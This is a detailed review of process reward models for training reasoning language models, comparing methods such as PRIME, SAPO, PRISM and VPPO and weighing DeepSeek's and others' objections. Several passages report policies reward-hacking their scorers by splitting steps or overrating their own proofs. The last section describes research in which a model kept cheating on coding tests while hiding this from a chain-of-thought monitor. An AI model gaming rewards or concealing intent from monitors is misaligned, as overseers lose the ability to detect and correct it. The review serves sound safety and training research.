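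The PRM that started as a copy of the policy gave the best results, even though it had no earlier training as a PRM. Cui and colleagues suspect that it did better because it learned only from the policy's own solutions. Making the PRM larger than the policy didn't help either. With a 7B policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

However, ranking whole solutions doesn't show whether the PRM identifies the faulty steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises implicit PRMs because developers train them to score whole solutions but use them to score prefixes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which token-level implicit rewards fit the training data well but often generalise poorly. If that is right, an implicit PRM needs the updates more than an ordinary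 PRM does.

The main experiment started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate worked solutions, and tested it on seven sets of mathematics and coding problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.8 |
| Outcome rewards only, 240 steps | 36.9 |
| PRIME, 240 steps | 41.0 |
| PRIME, 592 steps | 43.9 |

PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% as many steps. Cui and colleagues report that each step takes 24% longer, but their timings of 680 and 531 seconds give 28%. Even with 28% longer steps, PRIME would still be about twice as fast overall. It kept a 3.7% lead in a longer, 800-step comparison. It also improved three other reinforcement learning algorithms by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

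The extra 28% is the kind of overhead that DeepSeek objected to, but labelling reasoning steps afresh adds far more. VinePPO, for example, has the current policy continue its own partial solutions during training to estimate its chance of success. With a 1.1B model, VinePPO took 13.9 hours to run 96 training steps and PRIME took 1.2 hours, and they reached nearly the same accuracy (18.4% and 18.8%).

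PRIME needs a verified outcome for every solution it learns from, and those outcomes are also part of the policy's reward. Its experiments therefore don't show that an updated PRM could train a policy on its own. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* describes PRIME as limited to tasks where the outcome is either right or wrong. This seems slightly too strict, because PRIME's coding reward is the fraction of tests a program passes.

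The evidence for long reasoning traces is weaker. Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a 1.5B Qwen model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and its average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 52.0% in 330 steps. They report that PRIME reached a similar training reward to DeepScaleR, a published project, in a third as many steps. But they estimated DeepScaleR's reward curve from a figure in a blog post because its logs were broken, and they didn't run their own comparison by training the same model on outcome rewards.

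An accurate PRM also can't prevent every kind of stagnation. When Cui and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained the base model directly, it improved quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps. They think this happened because its solutions had become too similar.

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves between updates. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) retrains its PRM each round on the latest policy's attempts, then trains the next policy with a penalty for departing from the latest one. The PRM would be less accurate on text from a policy that strayed too far.

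### Checking suspected errors with new completions

Monte Carlo labels can follow a changing policy if that policy generates the completions, but labelling every step is slow. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labels only the steps around a suspected error. Its PRM scores each step of a solution, and the step where the score drops most is the suspect. In the pen solution, the scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85, so the suspect is step 3.

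The policy then continues the solution from just before step 3, the suspected error, and from just after it. If some continuation from before step 3 reaches the known answer and none from after it does, the PRM was right. If a continuation from after step 3 succeeds, step 3 gets the label "correct". If all continuations from before step 3 fail, the error probably came earlier, and step 2 gets the label "wrong".

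For 10,000 problems with ten solutions of eight steps each, checking every step takes 800,000 rounds of completions, while two checks per solution take 200,000. In practice, the method cut computation and time by a factor of two to three compared with labelling every step.

Like other Monte Carlo labels, these mark the faulty step 3 as correct if the policy can repair the error. The new completions keep the labels matched to the current policy's chances of success, but they don't make the labels more accurate about whether a step is correct.

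In each round, Chen and colleagues train a new PRM from the latest policy, use it to rank sampled solutions by their mean step score, and train the policy to prefer the higher-ranked ones. They tested this method on three small models for three rounds. The table compares the results with those of GRPO.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, SAPO | GSM8K, GRPO | MATH, SAPO | MATH, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
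| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34.2 | 41.6 | 46.2 | 31.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1 | 34.2 | 26.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1 | 49.7 | 44.7 | 24.2 | 24.4 |

On GSM8K, SAPO clearly beat GRPO for two of the three models. But on MATH, which the models hadn't trained on, GRPO was slightly or clearly ahead for all three. SAPO also doesn't reduce the need for verified answers, since every check compares completions with a known answer.

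One of the tests isolates the effect of a changing completer. Chen and colleagues paired PRMs and policies from different rounds on a fixed set of solutions. The steps the PRM flagged as errors agreed best with the policy's completions when both came from the same round. The text was the same for every PRM, but the policies' chances of success from each step had changed. In Qiao and colleagues' decomposition, the error from this change is the part that better fitting to the old policy can't remove. However, the test measures only agreement, and a PRM and a policy from the same round can agree on a wrong label.

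The policies in these experiments didn't change very much. All have at most 2 billion parameters, and three rounds raised their GSM8K accuracy by 7 to 12 points without turning them into reasoning models that write long traces.

### Training the PRM to rank steps

Even if a developer doesn't update a PRM, they can train it with its later use in mind. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that the usual training makes PRMs accept steps too readily. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because most failed solutions contain many sound steps. A PRM that learns one label at a time from such data can do well by approving most steps. On PRMBench, the 7B Qwen PRM accepted 95% of sound steps but also 69% of faulty ones.

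They consider wrongly accepted solutions worse than wrongly rejected ones, and support this with a result about best-of-N. Suppose a fraction p of solutions is right, and the PRM accepts a fraction α of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction m of right ones. With many samples, the chance that an accepted solution is right is

p(1 − m) / [ p(1 − m) + (1 − p)α ]

If α is zero, this equals 1 whatever m is, so if the scorer wrongly rejects correct solutions, the developer only has to sample more. If α is above zero, the result has a ceiling that more sampling can't raise, which is 34% for p = 1% and α = 2%.

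Agrawal and colleagues derive the contrast by setting one error rate to zero at a time, but all real PRMs make both kinds of mistake, which makes the contrast less sharp. In the same example, a PRM that also rejects half of the right solutions has a ceiling of 20%.

Their method, PRISM (unrelated to the judging method of the same name), trains on pairs of possible next steps after the same prefix. If r⁺ is the score of the good step and r⁻ that of the bad one, the loss is

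L = −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With scores of 2 and 1 the loss is 0.31, and with the scores swapped it is 1.31. The PRM therefore learns to rank the good step higher instead of fitting each label separately. This is closer to what a policy needs, because training raises the probability of a step according to how much better it scores than the alternatives.

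The loss compares only steps that follow the same prefix. Adding 5 to the score of every step that follows a given prefix wouldn't change the loss, but it could change which of two complete solutions best-of-N selects. Only the training data could prevent such shifts, and only indirectly.

Agrawal and colleagues got about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's labels, then expanded these to roughly 220,000 by using later steps of a solution as bad examples. For instance, after "Eight pens at £3 each come to £24", the PRM would learn to prefer "£24 is more than £20, so the discount applies" to "£24 minus £2.40 is £21.60", which is true but comes too early.

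These examples are hard to tell apart, as Agrawal and colleagues intended, and they make up nearly 90% of the pairs. They may cause problems as a policy improves, because stronger policies often skip routine steps and a PRM trained on them could score those policies lower for it.

PRISM reduced the share of faulty steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy rose by up to 22% in guided decoding and up to 33% in best-of-N, and Agrawal and colleagues report gains in policy training too. They use the term "policy-aware" to describe how a policy uses the scores. PRISM still takes its steps from PRM800K rather than from the policy, and it doesn't update the PRM as the policy changes. It needs no verified answers beyond the human labels already in PRM800K. Its largest reported gains come from search, which doesn't change the policy, so they can't show how accurate the PRM stays while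 a policy trains.

### Rewarding only what comes before the first error

A less demanding use of a PRM is to reward the correct steps at the start of a failed solution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, found that 88% of failed solutions had at least one correct step before the first error, and that on average 34% of the steps came before it. Their method, VPPO, checks the final answer first. If the answer is correct, the solution gets a reward of 1 and the PRM isn't used. If it is wrong, the PRM is used to locate the first error, and the text before that error gets a smaller reward α, set to 0.5.

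They also had the policy continue from these sound beginnings. For 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, all 32 of the policy's original attempts failed, but at least one continuation succeeded. The comparison is uneven because the policy got 32 further attempts from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per problem.

To obtain the training signal, VPPO averages the rewards over the tokens of each solution, averages the results over the eight solutions to a problem, and subtracts this from each token's reward. If the rewarded beginnings make up 40% of every failed solution, the signals are:

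| Right solutions out of 8 | Right solutions | Before the error | From the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 4 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 6 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.80 |

When all eight solutions fail, outcome rewards give no signal, but VPPO still reinforces the sound beginnings. This matters most on hard problems. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of a problem with H steps and few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with H when learning from outcomes alone, but roughly in proportion to H with their reward.

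On easier problems, the signal for sound beginnings becomes negative, though less negative than the signal for the rest. For a model that already follows instructions well, Liu and colleagues replace these negative values with zero so that training doesn't discourage good steps.

VPPO limits what a policy can gain from the PRM's mistakes. No token in a failed solution gets more than half the reward of a token in a correct one, however much the PRM overrates the solution. If the PRM finds no error in a failed solution, the solution gets no reward. The response "Thank you.", which the PRM wrongly rewarded in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, would therefore get none.

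The policy, which had to number its steps, still exploited the reward by splitting a large faulty step into many small ones, so that more text came before the error. Liu and colleagues responded by giving no reward for the last n tokens of each correct beginning, where n is the number of tokens in the question. The number of steps then fell substantially. This change removes the gain from adding a little text just before the error, but once the beginning is longer than n tokens, each additional token still earns a reward.

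The table shows average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks. The "averaged scores" column uses Zou and colleagues' rule, which combines the average step score with the outcome reward.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcomes only | Averaged scores | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

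All three policies did worse with averaged step scores added than with outcome rewards alone, and better with VPPO. VPPO's gains are small, and about two thirds of the 8B model's gain comes from a single benchmark. But the PRM makes each training step only about 10% longer.

Liu and colleagues also compared the PRM's accuracy on ProcessBench with its accuracy on the policy's own solutions, which few other projects have done. They used the 7B Qwen PRM and treated the first step with a score below 0.8 as the error. The table compares that step with the one labelled by experts in failed ProcessBench solutions, and with the one identified by OpenAI's o1 in 300 failed solutions from training.

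| The PRM's choice | ProcessBench | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Same step | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| An earlier step | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| A later step | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| No error found | 4.5% | 3.3% |

Harm occurs only when the PRM marks the first error too late, because it then rewards the faulty step, whereas marking it too early just leaves some sound steps without a reward. The share marked too late was only 2 percentage points higher for the policy in training, so this fixed PRM transferred well to solutions from a newer model family.

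However, the solutions came from the first three of five passes through about 8,000 MATH problems, and the results aren't broken down by stage, so a decline towards the end could have gone unnoticed. The solutions were also at most 4,096 tokens long and came from a model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. VPPO would avoid one problem with such traces, because it gives the full reward to a policy that corrects its error and gets the right answer. Like PRIME and SAPO, it needs a verified answer to every problem.

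A developer could also phase the PRM out by reducing the weight of its scores to zero during training. The PRM could then help while the policy is weak but would not influence the final updates.

### A PRM without labels

PURE kept most of its policies from hacking the PRM by mixing in verified answers for a tenth of the problems. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) repeated PURE's training with a PRM that had learned without step labels or final answers.

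One method trains a PRM on the solutions in PRM800K without using their labels. For each possible position of the first error, it inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the faulty step. It then measures the probability that a general model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to those signs. Placing several solutions in one sequence improved the estimates, because the model could use the earlier ones as examples. The PRM, built on the same 14B model, learns to choose positions that make the signs probable.

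This PRM averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the 14B model when it judged each solution separately and 56.5 for an earlier 7B PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. It was therefore mediocre at judging solutions, but it performed surprisingly well in reinforcement learning. The table gives the average accuracy on MATH, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The supervised PRM uses the same 14B model and solutions, with their human labels.

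| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 43.2 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Supervised PRM | 45.8* | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Supervised PRM and a tenth of answers | 46.5* | Collapsed | 47.2* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 47.3 | 54.3 | 48.6* |
| Unsupervised PRM and a tenth of answers | 47.2 | 54.1 | 48.2* |

(An asterisk marks results from the last saved version before reward hacking set in, in at least one run.)

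Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 training steps when trained with the supervised PRM, and the 1.5B model collapsed after several hundred. Both models completed training with the unsupervised PRM without signs of reward hacking, even when they received no verified answers. The supervised PRM had the same size and design and failed under the same training, so the training put enough pressure on the scorer to be a fair test.

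However, part of the unsupervised PRM's advantage may come from comparing it with an unusually fragile supervised PRM. Cheng and colleagues' PRM, also trained on PRM800K, lasted until about step 270 with the same 7B policy, and for the whole run once they added a tenth of the answers.

Gadetsky and colleagues investigated why their PRM was harder to hack but didn't settle the question. They never updated it, so its robustness can't come from adapting to the policy. The ProcessBench scores suggest that it doesn't come from greater accuracy on ordinary solutions either. The general Qwen2.5-7B model still learned to hack both PRMs before training ended.

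## Why did some developers of reasoning models drop process reward models?

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed DeepSeek-R1, used step rewards before it rejected them. Its paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the algorithm that later trained R1, and tested it with two learned reward models, one that scored whole solutions and one that scored each step. A 1.3B-parameter policy did better on two benchmarks when trained with the step scores.

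Neither run used verified answers directly as its reward. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a method that reinforced every solution with a right answer and ignored the rest, and it did worse than GRPO with a learned reward. But the two methods differ in algorithm as well as reward, so the comparison doesn't show that step scores beat answer checking under GRPO. DeepSeek had to choose between those two rewards for R1.

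The method also left policies an incentive to change the number of steps, because it added up step scores after normalising them by their average and standard deviation, as *ScalePRM* later did. Suppose one solution has four steps scored 0.9 and another has four scored 0.5. Their first steps get signals of +4 and −4. Splitting the better solution into eight steps, each still scored 0.9, would raise its first step's signal to about +5.7. Merging the worse solution into a single step instead would shrink its penalty to −2. A limit of 1,024 tokens per solution left little room for padding in these experiments.

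*DeepSeekMath* also notes that an old reward model might not be good enough for a policy that has improved. DeepSeek therefore retrained the reward model on the current policy's solutions, mixed with 10% of the older data. Two rounds of this improved a 7B policy, with most of the gain in the first round. Each round also reset the reference model to the current policy. Because a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, some of the gain may have come from letting the policy move further from where it started.

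### DeepSeek's three objections

By the time it published R1, DeepSeek counted PRMs among its "unsuccessful attempts". In the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek says it is hard to define steps in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. It adds that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining one takes extra computing power and complicates the training pipeline.

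DeepSeek concluded that the advantages of a PRM were limited compared with the computation it added to large-scale reinforcement learning. It also says that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, and that its own failures with PRMs don't mean the approach can't produce a good reasoning model.

The section on PRMs contains no results and doesn't describe the PRM, its labels or the rule that turned scores into rewards, any of which could have caused the trouble. In Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiments, for example, using summed step scores as the reward ruined the policy, but the same PRM did no harm with the Clip and Delta rules.

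Steps are hard to define, and policies trained in the PURE and *ScalePRM* projects gained reward by merging or splitting them. But developers don't have to rely on line breaks to separate steps. PRIME gives a reward to every token, and He and colleagues judge small steps first and then merge them into longer thoughts. These solutions come mostly from mathematics, but DeepSeek's objection concerns reasoning in general. A plan or a legal argument may not divide into pieces that are separately right or wrong.

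DeepSeek says that steps are hard to judge, that automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and that human labelling doesn't scale. *DeepSeekMath* had already said that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong, even though trained annotators made them. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K still found errors better than those they trained on automatic labels, so that figure alone is no reason to give up on PRMs. But it suggests that paying for more human labels wouldn't eliminate wrong labels.

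R1 has since weakened this objection. Prompted as a judge, it beat Qwen's 72B PRM on ProcessBench. DeepSeek tried PRMs early in R1's development, before it had the finished model to label steps with. A developer starting now has much better judges, although these judges may do less well on long traces.

DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable goes beyond the evidence. It cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that didn't test PRMs, and experiments that did test them had mixed results. Every PURE run that used only PRM scores ended in hacking, but Gadetsky and colleagues trained two of their three policies to the end with an unsupervised PRM and saw no sign of hacking.

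Those successful runs don't refute DeepSeek's claim either, because they were much shorter than its own training. The R1 supplement mentions runs of thousands of training steps for models that write long traces. In a run that long, a policy has more time to learn to exploit a flaw in the reward model, and overrated solutions that are rare at first can become dominant late in training. It would be fairer to say that reward hacking is likely without safeguards than that it is inevitable.

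### What a PRM costs when answers are easy to check

DeepSeek's conclusion about cost is more plausible than a claim that PRMs fail, and a developer can test it by measuring training time. If a PRM makes each training step longer by a fraction c, it saves time only if it reduces the number of steps by more than

c / (1 + c)

PRIME's overhead is 28%, so it must reduce the number of training steps by 22% to break even, and with a 7B policy it saved far more than that. VPPO's overhead is about 10%, so it must reduce the number by 9%.

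The calculation could give a different result for R1, whose base model has 671 billion parameters. PRIME needs two more models of the policy's size, which would take up a great deal of memory, while a program that checks answers needs no model in GPU memory. Such checks can be slow, but DeepSeek's system avoids most of the delay by running them while the GPUs are doing other work. A smaller PRM would reduce the overhead, and Cui and colleagues found that a 3B PRM did almost as well as a 7B one with a 7B policy. No one has published the same test at R1's scale.

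A PRM's benefit also depends on how often the policy succeeds, because step scores help most when every solution to a problem fails and answer checking gives no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. VPPO used 8 attempts per problem and *DeepSeekMath* used 64:

| Success rate per attempt | All 8 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
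| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | Almost never |

At a success rate of 5%, a developer could get a signal on nearly every problem by sampling 64 solutions instead of 8. Sampling would then take eight times as much compute, so a PRM that adds 10% to the compute for each training step might well use less. At a success rate of 20%, step scores help much less. A developer with plenty of problems can also choose those that the policy sometimes solves and save the harder ones for later. Step scores are therefore most useful on problems that are too hard for the current policy but important enough to keep in training.

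DeepSeek also found that reinforcement learning without a PRM worked better with larger policies. In its early experiments, a 7B and a 16B model didn't improve meaningfully on AIME, and their longer responses tended to become repetitive. It saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. Most public experiments with PRMs train policies of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so their gains and failures may not carry over to larger models.

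### Kimi's case for letting a policy go wrong

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a reasoning model, describes strong results without PRMs. Its main argument concerns value functions, which predict future success from a partial solution. Suppose a policy can take either a step that leads straight to the answer or one that contains an error. A perfect value function would give the faulty step a lower value, so training would discourage it. But if the policy takes that step, then corrects the error and reaches the answer, the whole attempt could teach it to work by trial and error. Rewarding only the final answer would reinforce that attempt.

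This is a hypothesis, and it is weaker than it looks against an exact value function. In the pen example, the policy's chance of success was 0.95 before it miscalculated the discount and 0.60 afterwards. Suppose training rewards a right answer with 1 and subtracts a baseline of 0.95. The miscalculation then gets +0.05 when the policy recovers and −0.95 when it doesn't. Its average signal is

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × (−0.95) = −0.35

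An exact value function scores the error −0.35 every time, because the error lowers the chance of success by 0.35. So over many samples, answer checking discourages the error just as strongly. Both methods reinforce the correction, but in a single attempt that recovers from the error, the outcome reward also credits the error.

The argument is stronger against a PRM that scores correctness, especially if the reward is the lowest step score, which a later correction can't raise. A policy trained this way might avoid any attempt that could be wrong. He et al.'s thought-level rewards are a compromise between scoring each step and rewarding only the answer.

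DeepSeek has a related but separate objection to value functions. It points out in the R1 supplement that a policy may revise or contradict its early text later in a long trace, which makes it hard to predict the final reward from a partial response. Kimi's argument would apply even to perfect predictions, whereas DeepSeek doubts that a model can learn to make good ones. DeepSeek's objection also applies to PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, because they too learn to predict the final outcome from a partial response.

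Checking only final answers limits which problems a policy can train on. Kimi's developers left proofs, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false questions out of reinforcement learning. A proof usually has no short answer to check. A policy that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so answer checking would often reward it for worthless reasoning.

### What Qwen and OpenAI have disclosed

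Alibaba's Qwen team published *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* in January 2025, and its PRMs are among the strongest in the comparisons above. However, Qwen says in its March 2025 post *QwQ-32B* that it trained this reasoning model with outcome-based rewards. A verifier checked the final answers to mathematics problems and a server ran the model's code against tests, "rather than relying on traditional reward models".

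That passage doesn't mention PRMs, but *Compact Reasoning*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the policy got no partial credit for intermediate steps. Qwen still used a learned reward in a second stage of training for general abilities, which combined a general reward model with rule-based checks, according to Weights & Biases' *QwQ 32B R1 Performance with 20x less parameters*. Qwen seems to have preferred a rule wherever one could decide whether the policy had succeeded. QwQ-32B shows that a developer could do without step rewards in mathematics and code, but Qwen's post doesn't report that they had failed, so it's unclear whether they would have made the model worse.

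Neither OpenAI's 2023 release of PRM800K nor the success of DeepSeek-R1 shows whether OpenAI trained o1 or its successors on step rewards. Lightman and colleagues used PRM800K to train a PRM that chose among solutions from a fixed policy, and they didn't train that policy on the PRM's scores.

Researchers have continued to develop intermediate rewards for problems with known answers. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports average accuracies of 43.6% and 52.3% for two Qwen mathematics models, compared with 39.1% and 49.6% for S-GRPO, another method with intermediate supervision. These results show that the way a developer supervises the reasoning matters, but because both methods supervise it, the comparison can't show whether doing so is worthwhile.

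### DeepSeek's return to judging the reasoning

DeepSeek's case against PRMs depended on having a good alternative. The R1 supplement says that rule-based rewards and rewards from language models that compare an answer with a known correct one both held up well against hacking. It adds that these comparisons work best for short, well-defined answers and generalise poorly to tasks such as long-form writing. Mathematical proofs pose a similar problem, since the whole argument must hold.

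Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a learned judge for this purpose. Their verifier reads a finished proof, lists the problems it finds and gives the proof a single score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. The verifier learned from proofs that mathematical experts had scored. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward was

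1 − |s′ − s|

This reward let the verifier score a flawed proof correctly while citing a flaw the proof didn't have. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the problems listed in the verifier's analysis exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's quality score for the analysis. The average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

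The policy that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment)

The second term is high only if the policy accurately predicts the verifier's score and describes real faults. The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks. The meta-verifier would probably give false claims a lower score, so the two rows where the policy overrates its proof show the maximum reward.

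| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't find a proof therefore gets more reward for admitting it than for claiming success. This addresses a problem that Shao and colleagues saw before they added the second term, when the policy tended to declare its own proofs correct even though the verifier easily found flaws in them.

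As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so Shao and colleagues keep retraining the verifier. For each new proof, they run many independent analyses and have the meta-verifier check the ones that report a problem. The proof gets the lowest score that enough valid analyses support. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, it gets a score of 1. They send unclear cases to human experts or drop them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling completely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

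Repeated analysis helps with errors that the verifier catches only occasionally. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error, the chance that at least one finds it is 57% with eight analyses and 99.9% with 64. But if the verifier can't detect the error, every analysis will miss it, the flawed proof will get a label of 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept it. Xie and colleagues' relabelling has the same weakness.

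Human experts did check the policy's best competition work. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, ran 64 analyses of each proof and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. These results are strong evidence that proofs which survive this much checking are usually sound. They are weaker evidence of how often the policy got flawed proofs past the verifier during training, when its proofs would have faced fewer checks.

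In a less independent comparison, DeepSeekMath-V2 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, but the final version of DeepSeek's own verifier marked the proofs. DeepSeek had trained its model to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier, so the model may have had an advantage over the other two beyond the quality of its proofs.

The verifier grades whole proofs rather than individual steps, so it is not a PRM in the usual sense. This avoids having to define steps, and the policy can't gain reward by splitting or merging them. But the verifier still has to judge whether the reasoning is correct, and Shao and colleagues retrain it repeatedly, which takes the kind of extra resources DeepSeek objected to in R1. DeepSeek evidently accepted this when there was no answer to check. That fits its original conclusion that PRMs add too little to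 justify the resources they need, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that learned judges of reasoning don't work. The experiments don't compare whole-proof grades with step scores, so they don't show whether step scores would have helped too.

### Why some developers leave reasoning unrewarded

Another objection to PRMs, though not one of DeepSeek's reasons, is that rewarding the text of the reasoning may teach a policy to stop writing down its intention to cheat, which would make it harder to monitor. This objection would apply even to an accurate PRM that was easy to train and run. Developers of reasoning models increasingly use a second model to read the chain of thought for signs of cheating or other unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably such monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions.

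Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat to pass the tests. A monitor read the model's chain of thought, and the model lost reward when the monitor detected signs of cheating. Light training against the monitor improved the model's behaviour. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

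OpenAI has since included this concern in its training guidelines. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and expects them to change.

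OpenAI already had a policy against directly grading chains of thought, but it discovered that graders had seen them in some training runs for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* covers OpenAI's analysis of the accident. According to the review, graders at Anthropic could also see the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the accident didn't damage monitorability. Occasional exposure may therefore do little harm, but this doesn't show that a PRM would be safe, because a PRM bases a reward on the reasoning in every solution it scores.

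OpenAI's policy is better evidence about its recent training than PRM800K is. A PRM that rewarded steps in the chain of thought would break that policy, so OpenAI presumably doesn't use one that way on purpose. We can't infer from the policy whether such a PRM would improve a model's mathematics.

It is unclear how far Baker and colleagues' result applies to PRMs. Their monitor penalised signs of cheating, so the policy could earn more reward by hiding what it was doing. A PRM that checks arithmetic doesn't penalise stated intentions, but it can still cause the written reasoning to diverge from whatever produces the answer, because it rewards steps that look correct to it. Tiwari and colleagues' Skywork run shows that a policy can learn a style the PRM scores highly, but not that the policy was concealing anything.

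To test this directly, a developer could train one policy on final answers and another on final answers plus step scores, give both the same opportunities to cheat, and compare how often a monitor catches each. The policies would have to cheat about equally often without being caught by other means. Otherwise, a lower catch rate could mean either that a policy cheats less or that its cheating is harder to detect.

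The concern also doesn't apply to every use of a PRM. Using one to choose among finished solutions doesn't train the policy, so it doesn't affect how the policy reasons unless the developer later trains on the chosen solutions. A verifier can grade a finished proof without seeing the working that led to it. PRIME is less clear-cut, because it needs labels only for final answers but still computes a reward for each token of the reasoning. VPPO rewards the reasoning only in failed solutions, but those may be where a monitor is most useful for finding out what went wrong.
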